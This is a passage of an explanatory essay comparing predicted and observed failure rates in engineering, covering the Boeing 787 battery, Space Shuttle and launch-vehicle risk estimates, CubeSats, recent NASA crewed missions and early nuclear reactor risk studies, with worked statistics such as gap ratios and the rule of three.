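# Predicted and observed failure rates in new technologies, and what they imply for AI safety cases

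## What is a predicted failure rate, and how can it be compared with what happened?

A predicted failure rate is an estimate, recorded before a system enters service, of how often the system will fail. Engineers make these estimates for rockets, reactors, aircraft parts, medical devices and software, usually because a regulator or customer wants to know whether the system is safe enough to use. They express the rate as failures per flight, per flight hour, per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) or per demand (each occasion on which the system has to act). Once the system has been in use for a while, anyone with the records can divide the number of failures by the amount of use and compare the result with the prediction.

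In a safety assessment dated September 2009, Boeing predicted that a cell in the 787's new lithium-ion battery would vent, releasing hot gas and electrolyte, about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in nine days, first on an aircraft parked in Boston and then on one climbing over Japan. The whole fleet had by then logged less than 52,000 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Boston event. The Japan Transport Safety Board's report on the second event, *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), gives an actual rate of about 4 in 100,000 flight hours, which is about 400 times the rate Boeing predicted.

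Boeing used the predicted rate long before anyone could check it. It relied on that rate, and on one test in which the battery's maker drove a nail through a cell, when it concluded that a short circuit inside a cell would produce some smoke and nothing worse. Boeing proposed leaving that test out of certification, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed. When Japanese investigators later repeated the nail test with the battery earthed as it is in the aircraft, the overheating spread from cell to cell.

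Anyone who judges a safety case is in the FAA's position. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases come from high-hazard industries, and some AI developers now write them too. People use the probabilities in a safety case to help decide which tests to run and which safeguards to build, so an error in one can survive until the system is in use. Still, nobody should take 400 as a typical error. Two government boards wrote long reports about this battery because it failed, and parts that work as predicted don't get that attention.

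### Where the numbers come from

Engineers have long predicted the failure rate of electronics by adding up the failure rates of the parts. An analyst lists every chip and connector, looks up a failure rate for each in a handbook, adjusts it for the part's quality and surroundings, and adds the results. A circuit board with 200 parts, each at 0.01 failures per million hours, has a predicted rate of 2 failures per million hours. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, a review by Peter, Das and Pecht of the US military's handbook, traces the effort to quantify reliability back to the electronic tubes of the Second World War and uses case studies to show how the method's shortcomings affect its predictions. One shortcoming is that the sum leaves out mistakes in the circuit's design, because it includes only the failure rates of parts.

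The usual method for a whole plant or vehicle is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios, gives each a probability and adds up the probabilities. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduce PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Analysts mostly answer these with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a disturbance and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree traces the failure of one safeguard back to its possible causes.

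Take an invented tank that has to stay cool. Its main pump stops once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. Behind it stand a backup pump and a valve that lets in water from a reserve. The backup pump's fault tree has two causes, a dead motor (6 in 1,000 demands) and a dead power supply (4 in 1,000). Either is enough to stop the pump, so they add, to 0.01. Let the valve also stick in 0.01 of demands. The event tree then has three ends:

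| After the main pump stops | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup pump starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Backup pump fails, valve opens | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both fail, tank overheats | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Overheating by this route should happen once in 100,000 years. A full PRA repeats this calculation for every other event that could start an accident. Suppose that a pipe leak, at 0.001 a year, disables the backup pump and leaves only the valve. That adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, which doubles the total to 0.00002, or once in 50,000 years, even though leaks are a hundred times rarer than pump stoppages. PRA is useful largely because it can show that a rare event adds as much risk as a common one. The first comprehensive study of reactors, in 1975, showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to the total risk than the large break that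 designers had planned for.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is right only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the valve runs off the same power supply as the backup pump, losing that supply disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The first scenario then comes to at least 0.1 × 0.004, or 0.0004 a year, which is forty times the figure in the table. The sum also leaves out any accident that nobody thought to list. In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett define these risks as scenarios that analysts omit or whose importance they do not fully understand. They consider PRA generally good at finding combinations of component failures but typically poor at finding interactions that no designer intended.

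Siu and colleagues deny that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) predicts anything. They compare it to a model of two fair dice, in which seven is the most likely total but the next roll need not be a seven. This is a fair defence of a PRA after a single accident, but a weaker one after thousands of reactor-years, because a long record can test a PRA much as a thousand rolls can test whether dice are fair. In the same guide, they concede that a large difference between calculated and observed rates is a useful reason to re-examine the models.

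Where there is neither a handbook nor a record, estimates rely on judgement, which can err in either direction. Early reactor PRAs used expert opinion to estimate the frequency of initiating events, the disturbances that start a scenario. According to Siu and colleagues, later statistics showed that those opinions were too pessimistic. Experts can also disagree widely. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

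Some published failure rates are requirements rather than estimates. A regulator sets a limit, a design team copies it into its requirements, and later somebody quotes the requirement as if an analyst had calculated it. Boeing believed that only overcharging could set the 787's battery on fire, so it required overcharging to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Quartz's *The one-in-a-billion risk of battery fire* reported this as the chance Boeing gave to a battery fire. Judging Boeing by that figure makes its error look a hundred times worse than judging it by the 1 in 10 million figure. The 1 in 10 million figure also matched a requirement, since Boeing had asked for a probability of smoke below exactly that value. A calculation also supported it, but a reader who saw only the number could not have known that.

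### The gap ratio, and when it is fair

The gap ratio is the observed failure rate divided by the claimed probability of failure. The claim was too optimistic if the ratio is above 1 and too pessimistic if it is below 1. For the battery, the ratio is 4 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 1 × 10⁻⁷, or 400.

The gap ratio is meaningful only if both rates measure the same thing in the same unit. Each 787 carries two of these batteries. If Boeing's figure was per battery rather than per aircraft, the fleet had logged about 104,000 battery-hours, and the gap ratio drops to a little under 200.

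Predicted and observed rates must also use the same definition of failure. In Boston a mechanic saw two small flames at the battery, but none of the firefighters saw any. Japanese investigators found that the second battery did not catch fire. Both batteries vented, but the number of fires is one or none, depending on which witness is believed. Siu and colleagues warn of a similar problem in reactor studies, where people wrongly treat "core damage" and "core melt" as synonyms. Damage comes first, and in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island about 40 minutes passed before the fuel began to melt.

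Anyone comparing predicted and observed rates also has to specify which predicted number they are using, because a careful PRA gives a range. Siu and colleagues give an example for core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. Their hypothetical plant has a 90% range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with a most likely value of 1.4 in a million, a median of 10 in a million and a mean of 27 in a million. A critic who uses the most likely value and a defender who uses the mean will report gap ratios that differ by a factor of 19, from the same analysis and the same accidents.

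A failure rate counts as a prediction only if someone wrote it down before the outcome. The 787 assessment qualifies because it predates the aircraft's first flight by three months. NASA's analysts later recalculated the Shuttle's early risk using data that included both of its accidents. Such a recalculation may well be the best available estimate of the true danger, but the accidents cannot be used to test it because it already takes them into account.

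Published comparisons often set a prediction for one period of a system's life against failures from another. This distorts the result because new systems fail more often than old ones. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated 19 families of launch vehicle introduced between 1957 and the end of the century, and found that 28% of early launches (the first five of each family that had flown at least five times) failed, against about 7% of all launches. If a designer had correctly predicted a 7% failure rate for the mature rocket, checking that prediction against the first five launches would have given a gap ratio of 4. A prediction of 7% for the first five launches would have been far too low, but would have looked accurate when compared with the full record.

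Benjamin and colleagues define a safety threshold as the highest tolerable probability of loss when a system first goes into operation. A safety goal applies once the system has run long enough for engineers to find and correct the early surprises. Analysts also need to say which of these periods a claimed probability describes, but they seldom do. Because a PRA adds up the risks that analysts already know about, its total is usually nearer to the mature rate than to the rate on the first few uses, whichever they meant to estimate. This matters most for first-generation systems, whose design or combination of parts has little or no operating history.

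The battery's gap ratio depends on the period counted. The Japan Transport Safety Board also gives a later count of three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, which lowers the ratio to somewhere above 120. But the third event, in January 2014, happened after Boeing had redesigned the battery, so the later count covers two designs.

### What a handful of failures can show

Serious failures are rare, so most comparisons rest on very few of them, and sometimes on none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds, without monitors, and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The risk is evidently low, but this result does not show that it is zero.

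If the chance of failure is p on each trial, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 1-in-20 chance of occurring, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, solves this by taking logarithms. The right-hand side becomes about −3.00, and for small p the left-hand side is close to −np, so p is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this rule of three "very accurate for large n". For the hospital, the rule gives an upper bound of 3%.

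With no failures in 300 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 3/300, or 1% (0.99% by exact calculation). The upper bound rises to 1.2% if the statistician splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval, as is usual when some failures have occurred. Such a result cannot establish a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because a system that fails ten times as often would still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

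The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of the rate itself. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance extends it to some effects found only after a drug is on sale, so the stated frequency of a very rare effect can be well above the true one.

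Two failures in 100 trials give an observed rate of 2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.24% to 7.0%, a 29-fold range. If the designers had claimed a rate of 1 in 100, the gap ratio (observed rate divided by claimed rate) would be 2, but the data would be consistent with any ratio from 0.24 to 7, so they wouldn't show whether the claim was too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the designers had claimed 1 in 1,000, the gap ratio would be 20 and its lowest plausible value 2.4, so the claim was too optimistic, though by how much would remain very uncertain.

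The 787's record is clearly inconsistent with Boeing's prediction. Two battery ventings in 52,000 hours give an interval for the true rate of roughly 0.5 to 14 per 100,000 hours, which is about 47 to 1,400 times the rate Boeing predicted. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Under the rule of three, directly supporting a claim of one failure per 10 million flight hours takes 30 million hours without a failure, almost 600 times what the fleet had flown by January 2013. No test programme runs for anywhere near that many hours, so a claim of such a low rate has to be based on a calculation or on the record of something else.

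### Borrowing another system's record

A reference class is the set of earlier systems whose record an analyst uses to estimate the failure rate of a new one. To pool their records, the analyst must assume the systems are exchangeable, meaning alike enough that a failure in one of them, or a year without a failure, is evidence about the others.

Boeing's 1 in 10 million came from a reference class. GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, had no service history for the new cell, so it used about 14,000 large industrial cells of similar construction, among which it knew of no failures. From zero failures and the total operating time it calculated an upper bound, much as the rule of three does, but at 60% confidence instead of 95%. The Japan Transport Safety Board rightly objected to the 60%, but the confidence level explains little of the gap between the predicted and observed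 rates. With no failures in a total operating time of n, the bound is about 0.92/n at 60% confidence and 3/n at 95%, so the stricter standard would have raised the predicted rate by a factor of 3.3 and left a gap ratio of about 120. Even at the bottom of the interval for the observed rate, the ratio would still be 14.

Most of the error therefore probably lies in treating the industrial cells and the aircraft cells as alike. Their chemistry differed, but GS Yuasa held that this could change the effects of a failure and not its probability. The company's analysis did not cover differences in how the two kinds of cell would be used, or in what surroundings. The Japanese board pointed out that the industrial standard that probably supplied the 60% figure covers electronic parts made continuously to substantially the same design, and it concluded that the calculation was probably inappropriate.

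Exchangeability tends to hold better for parts than for whole systems. Siu and colleagues consider it approximately valid for the components of a nuclear plant, where failure rates from operating experience have generally agreed with the values in PRAs. They reject it for entire plants, and this question is at the root of a long dispute over pooling data from the world's reactors. An analyst can always narrow the class until its members are alike, but each narrowing removes operating time, which reduces n and raises the bound of 3/n. For a first-generation system, the narrowest class has almost no members, so the analyst has to argue from different systems, and nobody has yet measured how much the differences matter.

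## How did launch vehicles and spacecraft compare with their estimates?

NASA flew the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft with a crew on every flight, 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights ended in disaster. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, on the 25th flight, after hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings in a booster joint. Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. The observed rate was therefore about 1 loss in 68 flights. Analysts and managers estimated this risk many times, with results ranging from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000.

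### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

Benjamin and colleagues record two consultancies' estimates of the Shuttle's risk from its first years. J. H. Wiggins Co. used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax reworked that analysis using more data and got about 1 in 35. Weatherwax was reviewing the risk of launching nuclear material because NASA planned to launch planetary probes with plutonium power supplies.

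NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, far lower than the engineers' 1 in 100. Feynman compared the two figures in an appendix to the official report on Challenger, and pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. In a February 1985 document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If it meant "ought", the managers had mistaken a requirement for an estimate, as some readers of the 787's paperwork did.

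There is even some doubt about what the managers believed. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) quotes a March 2026 report by NASA's inspector general, according to which the Shuttle's managers thought they were operating at a risk of 1 in 100, the figure Feynman attributed to the engineers.

The first of NASA's own PRAs, in 1995, covered the propulsion elements and three systems of the Orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. It estimated the risk at 1 in 131, and an unpublished update in 1998 put it at 1 in 234. After the loss of Columbia, NASA built a full-scope model, and its successive versions between 2003 and 2010 gave estimates between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

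*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) describes two of those versions. The 2006 version put the risk at 1 in 67 and the 2009 version at 1 in 85, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. In the 2006 version, debris hitting the Orbiter during ascent accounted for a risk of 1 in 250 by itself. In 1998, NASA's analysts had estimated the total risk at 1 in 234.

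Hamlin and colleagues say that their result "highly agrees with flight history", which then stood at two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. However, the analysts built the model after both accidents, so the agreement does not test the method. The estimate of 1 in 85 also describes a Shuttle that NASA had improved after Columbia, while most of the 129 flights used earlier versions. The six remaining flights all landed safely, but that would have been more likely than not even if the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight.

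### Two losses, many gap ratios

The accidents also led NASA to recalculate the risk of the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) adjusted the final PRA to the design at each stage of the programme, and estimated that the risk on the first flight had been about 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper account of the same work with slightly different figures, 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen.

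The early claims can therefore be compared with at least three figures: the whole record, the record up to and including Challenger, and the hindsight estimate for the first flight.

| Claim, per flight | Gap ratio against 2 losses in 135 | Against 1 loss in the first 25 | Against the hindsight 1 in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 8,300 |
| Wiggins, low end, 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 400 | 830 |
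| Wiggins, high end, 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 40 | 83 |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Weatherwax, 1 in 35 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 1995 PRA, 1 in 131 | 1.9 | – | – |
| 1998 PRA, 1 in 234 | 3.5 | – | – |

The choice of estimate can change the ratio between observed and predicted failure rates by a factor of nearly 3,000, while the choice of outcome changes it by a factor of about six at most. Someone could therefore quote the managers' estimate to argue that engineers are hopeless at estimating risk, or Weatherwax's to argue the opposite.

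The record of two losses in 135 flights rules out the managers' figure and counts heavily against Wiggins's, but it is consistent with both the engineers' 1 in 100 and Weatherwax's 1 in 35. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the high end of Wiggins's range, it would have been about 1 in 120, and at the engineers' figure, 39%. Weatherwax's figure implies nearly four losses on average, but a programme with that risk would still have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

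The engineers' figure is weaker evidence of good prediction than its ratio suggests, because Feynman collected it after Challenger and the accident may have influenced it. Wiggins and Weatherwax both made their estimates before any Shuttle was lost. The PRAs of the 1990s were also predictions, but only for the flights that followed them. By 1999 NASA had flown the Shuttle 94 times. One Shuttle was lost in the remaining 41 flights, which gives the 1998 figure of 1 in 234 a gap ratio of about 6. That ratio is weak evidence that the estimate was too low, because even if the true risk had been 1 in 234, there would have been a 16% chance of losing at least one of those 41 flights.

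The hindsight figures also need some caution. If the risk really was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. At a constant 1 in 12, the chance is 12%. NASA may have been lucky, or the recalculation may be somewhat too pessimistic, as could easily happen when analysts already know which parts failed. Weatherwax's figure was within a factor of three of the hindsight estimate more than two years before Challenger. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in its last years, was therefore too generous when he said in Pearlman's account that "there was no way to know at the time", although nobody could have known about the particular piece of foam.

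### Engines, boosters and warnings short of an accident

Feynman's appendix also estimates failure rates for parts of the Shuttle, and some of these estimates can now be compared with a full record. For the solid-fuel boosters, the range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of all earlier solid rockets, about 1 in 25. Because that count included early failures of new designs, Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket, or somewhat under 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. He thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the rate per flight is double the rate per booster.

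One of the first 50 boosters failed, which matches the mature rate of 1 in 50. NASA then redesigned the booster, and none of the next 220 failed. The rate over the whole programme was therefore 1 in 270, so the estimate of 1 in 50 was about five times too high. The 2009 PRA estimated the chance of a catastrophic solid rocket motor failure at 1 in 1,530 per flight, well below what Feynman thought possible. The flight record is too short to confirm this, because 220 boosters without a failure only show that the rate is probably below about 1 in 74 per booster.

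Feynman heard four estimates of the risk that the shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines would fail. Managers said 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre, who reported to those managers, 1 in 300. An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman then worked out a rough figure from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more unforeseen fault in the next 250,000 seconds, which is about 500 missions for a single engine at roughly 500 seconds each. He concluded that, because of unforeseen faults alone, nobody could claim a risk below 1 in 500 for the three engines together.

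Neither Shuttle accident began in a main engine. That record over 135 flights is compatible with all four estimates, though only just with the consultant's upper figure, which implied about a 7% chance of no such failures. The 2009 PRA put the chance of a catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652, about half the Marshall engineers' figure and roughly 150 times the managers'. The PRA is also an estimate, but it was based on far more data.

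Checking a very low probability of failure directly would take an impossible number of flights, but Feynman argued that if the true risk is not low, problems short of an accident will appear fairly soon. The Shuttle had many such problems. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on several flights before Challenger. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode, so any erosion showed that they did not understand the joint. Engineers also found cracks in the blades of the engines' fuel pumps, and NASA came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure.

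Feynman considered the system for checking the flight software to be of the highest quality, and saw none of the gradual loosening of standards he had found with the boosters and engines. A separate team tested the software as a hostile customer would and treated every error it found as serious. In the software's whole history, the team had found only about six unexpected errors at that stage.

### Where the factor of 5 comes from

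Benjamin and colleagues report that just before the 25th flight, the Shuttle's actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have predicted. Nobody had carried out such a PRA by then, and the "actual risk" is itself a calculation, so the factor of five is not a gap ratio.

They started from the hindsight model, whose scenarios for the first flight add up to 8.3%, the 1 in 12 given above. To show what a PRA would have looked like had neither accident occurred, they changed two entries, debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, to the much lower values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme. The total fell to 2.4%, or 1 in 42, so the full risk on the first flight was about 3.5 times the risk that analysts would have recognised. The same comparison gave a factor of about 5 before the 25th flight and about 3 before the 87th.

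The result depends heavily on both totals. The lower one assumes that an analyst in the early 1980s would have given the boosters and the foam the values that NASA assigned decades later, after fixing both. That assumption is a guess, but it has some support. Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers knew before the accidents that cold could make O-rings fail and that foam could damage the Orbiter, which is why they call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown. Weatherwax's actual estimate of 1 in 35 is also close to their hypothetical 1 in 42.

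The higher total is the hindsight estimate, about 1 in 10 by the 25th flight. Dividing it by 5 gives a hypothetical PRA result of about 1 in 50. NASA lost one Shuttle in those 25 flights, and 1 in 25 is only twice 1 in 50. So the factor could be 2 or 5, depending on whether it is based on the flight record or the hindsight estimate, and one loss is too few to settle which is right. The factor's origin matters because NASA's suggested safety margins for new systems draw on it.

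In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding make a similar comparison and also find the Shuttle's PRAs many times too favourable. They attribute much of the optimism to leaving out human mistakes. In 1999, for example, a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one, and the checks did not catch it.

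Williams and colleagues score a programme on the human causes behind past failures. For the Titan IV and Centaur combination, their method estimated a 4.46% chance of failure, and the actual rate was 6.67%, a gap ratio of 1.5. The estimate was close, but they made it after the programme had ended, and they found that some of the underlying scores were well off.

### Early launches of other rockets

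The Shuttle is a single system, so other rockets might supply more comparisons. In Benjamin and colleagues' count of 19 launch families, the 28% early failure rate is based on 21 failures in 75 early launches by 15 of the families. Of all 3,665 launches, 251 failed. Five of the 19 families failed on their first launch.

Most of these programmes had no PRA, and the earliest could not have had one, so there is usually no claimed probability to compare with the observed failure rate. The fourfold difference between 28% and 7% therefore measures how much worse rockets do when they are new, and is not a gap ratio. Cross and Vesely provide better evidence of a gap in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, where they say that new vehicles have failed early significantly more often than their PRAs predicted.

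Individual vehicles also varied widely around the average. Three of the first five launches failed for the Soviet Soyuz family, the American Atlas and India's rockets. None of the first five failed for the Shuttle or the Ukrainian Zenit. The Shuttle's five safe flights gave NASA very little evidence about its risk, because even at the hindsight estimate of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of five safe flights in a row was about 65%.

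These rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Benjamin and colleagues counted a launch as failed if it did not reach orbit, and ignored partial failures. In *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, Go, Lawrence and colleagues (2017) examined 795 American launches between 1980 and 2015 and found errors by the launch vehicle in 52 of them (6.5%). Of those 52, 31 (3.9% of all launches) failed to put their payload into orbit, 13 reached the wrong orbit, and eight reached the right orbit but not as planned or with damage from the launch. Columbia's last flight is among those eight. If only failures to reach orbit count, the Shuttle failed once in 135 flights, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was slightly too pessimistic.

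### What CubeSat builders expected

CubeSats are small, cheap satellites that universities and companies build largely from off-the-shelf parts. Unlike large rockets, they have many builders who have each given an estimate, and a record long enough to compare with those estimates. Langer and Bouwmeester (2016), in *Reliability of CubeSats*, collected the histories of 178 CubeSats that had reached orbit by mid-2014, of which 70 had failed. In late 2014 they sent a survey to 987 people connected with CubeSat programmes and got 113 complete replies.

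Langer and Bouwmeester asked how likely a university-built CubeSat was to fail within its first six months, and the average answer was 49%. They also asked people working on a satellite how likely it was to fail during its planned lifetime, and the 88 who answered gave an average of 16.5%. The paper gives the difference as "more than 23%", though its averages are 32 points apart. As the paper says, the builders may have been too optimistic about their own satellites or too pessimistic about other people's.

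The record suggests that builders were too optimistic about their own satellites and too pessimistic about other people's. About 18% of the 178 satellites never showed any sign of life after release, which is already more than the failure rate that builders expected for their own satellites over a whole mission. Between 27% and 41% had failed by 100 days, and between 35% and 52% by two years (both are 95% ranges). The simplest curve that Langer and Bouwmeester fitted to the data implies about 34% at six months. Builders had estimated 49% for other people's satellites, which gives a gap ratio of about 0.7. For their own satellites the ratio is about 2, and higher if they planned to operate them for longer than six months.

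This comparison has a serious weakness because the 178 satellites had already flown, whereas the 16.5% estimate was for satellites still on the ground. The teams building those may have learned from the earlier failures, and Langer and Bouwmeester did not track how the new satellites performed in orbit. The 16.5% is also a rough average of widely scattered answers. The bell curve they fitted to the answers is so wide that more than a fifth of it lies below zero. Still, the failure rate would have to fall a lot for 16.5% to be correct, and 34% of those surveyed had used no method to quantify risk or reliability.

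### Crewed spaceflight since 2024

NASA has become more careful about the numbers it gives for crewed flight, but they are not always easier to check. For the commercial spacecraft that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it set a limit of 1 in 270 on the chance of losing the crew. According to Wall, the inspector general's March 2026 report gives 1 in 200 for a 210-day mission of this type. By the rule of three, it would take about 810 flights without a loss to directly support the 1 in 270 figure.

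Boeing's Starliner first flew with a crew in June 2024. Propulsion failures briefly left it unable to control its movement as it approached the International Space Station, and it docked only after the crew and controllers regained control. NASA brought it back empty that September, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft the following March. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt.

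This flight provides almost no evidence about the 1 in 270 estimate, because it adds only one flight without a loss. It is much more useful as a warning of the type Feynman had in mind. NASA's investigators found hardware failures, gaps in testing and poor decisions by leaders, which together had created risks inconsistent with the agency's own safety standards. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, but a mishap does not have to be close to fatal to qualify. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that $2 million in losses is enough, and that the flight had exceeded this about a hundredfold. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that the label did not put the flight on a level with Challenger or Columbia, but he also criticised the agency for not applying it from the start. NASA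 took 20 months to apply it, and any count of its most serious mishaps made during that time would have omitted this flight.

In March 2026 NASA declined to estimate the risk of Artemis II, a flight to take four astronauts around the Moon. Wall reports that Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, told a briefing, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it." John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets fail about half the time on their first flight, and that a crewed programme that launches regularly might expect about 1 failure in 50 on its second or third. Artemis II was its rocket's second flight but came more than three years after the first, so Honeycutt placed its risk somewhere between those two rates. The first rate depends on which rockets are counted, since only 5 of Benjamin and colleagues' 19 families, or 26%, failed on their first launch.

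A single successful flight could not narrow that range much. The chance of success is 98% if the risk of failure is 1 in 50, and 50% if it is 1 in 2, so a success would favour the lower risk by a factor of only about two.

NASA had calculated the chances of losing the mission or the crew, but Honeycutt was "not sure we understand what they mean". In the models, small meteoroids and orbital debris are the greatest danger, but the trouble in both Shuttle accidents started during launch. This is a reasonable worry but weak evidence against the models. The 2009 Shuttle PRA attributed 31% of the total risk to such impacts, and at that share there is nearly an even chance that neither of two accidents would involve one. NASA's decision not to publish a number is understandable given how little data there was, but when an agency publishes no number, nobody can check afterwards how accurate its analysts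 were.

NASA has published limits on the risk it will accept of losing the crew on a Moon landing mission. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives these limits as 1 in 40 during operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip, although Wall presents them as the inspector general's estimates.

The Artemis lunar landers have no flight record to compare with their estimates yet. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (2026) still gives 2028 as the target for the first landing, on Artemis IV. SpaceX and Blue Origin will first land their craft without a crew, but according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), those test flights need not carry life support or airlocks. SpaceX's also need not carry the elevator that astronauts will use to return to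 the cabin, about 115 feet above the ground. A successful test would therefore be evidence about a somewhat different vehicle. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* warns that NASA will have no means of rescuing the astronauts if the crewed lander fails badly. Directly supporting a loss rate of 1 in 30 would take about 90 missions without a loss, and NASA plans two landings in 2028.

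## How did nuclear reactors compare with their estimates?

Crewed spacecraft have flown too rarely to test most claims about their safety. Power reactors have a much longer record, about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012, including several accidents that melted fuel. Analysts disagree about how many of those accidents to count and what the total implies for any particular reactor.

### The Reactor Safety Study

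The earliest estimates of how likely a serious reactor accident was were close to guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely it was that a reactor would suddenly lose its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and containment building would also fail. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives their answer as around 1 in a million per reactor-year, and quotes the commission as saying that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". According to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014), General Electric calculated a figure of one in a million in 1966 by reasoning that each of a reactor's three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years and multiplying the three probabilities. This ignores common-cause failures, in which one event disables several subsystems.

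In 1972 the commission set up a team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to carry out the first comprehensive PRA of reactors. It took three years and about $4 million. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulating reactors, so it published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

The team traced thousands of possible accident paths and added up the probabilities of those that ended in melted fuel (a core melt). The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 50 per million reactor-years. At that rate, the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980 would together have a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, which puts the chance of a core melt between 1 in 100,000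 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

The summary of WASH-1400 was more confident than this range suggests. It said that reactors of the types studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, and called this record "significant". By the rule of three, the record shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year, and Raju rightly objects that it has no bearing on a claim of 1 in 20,000. The team also thought they were unlikely to have overlooked any accident that would change the total much.

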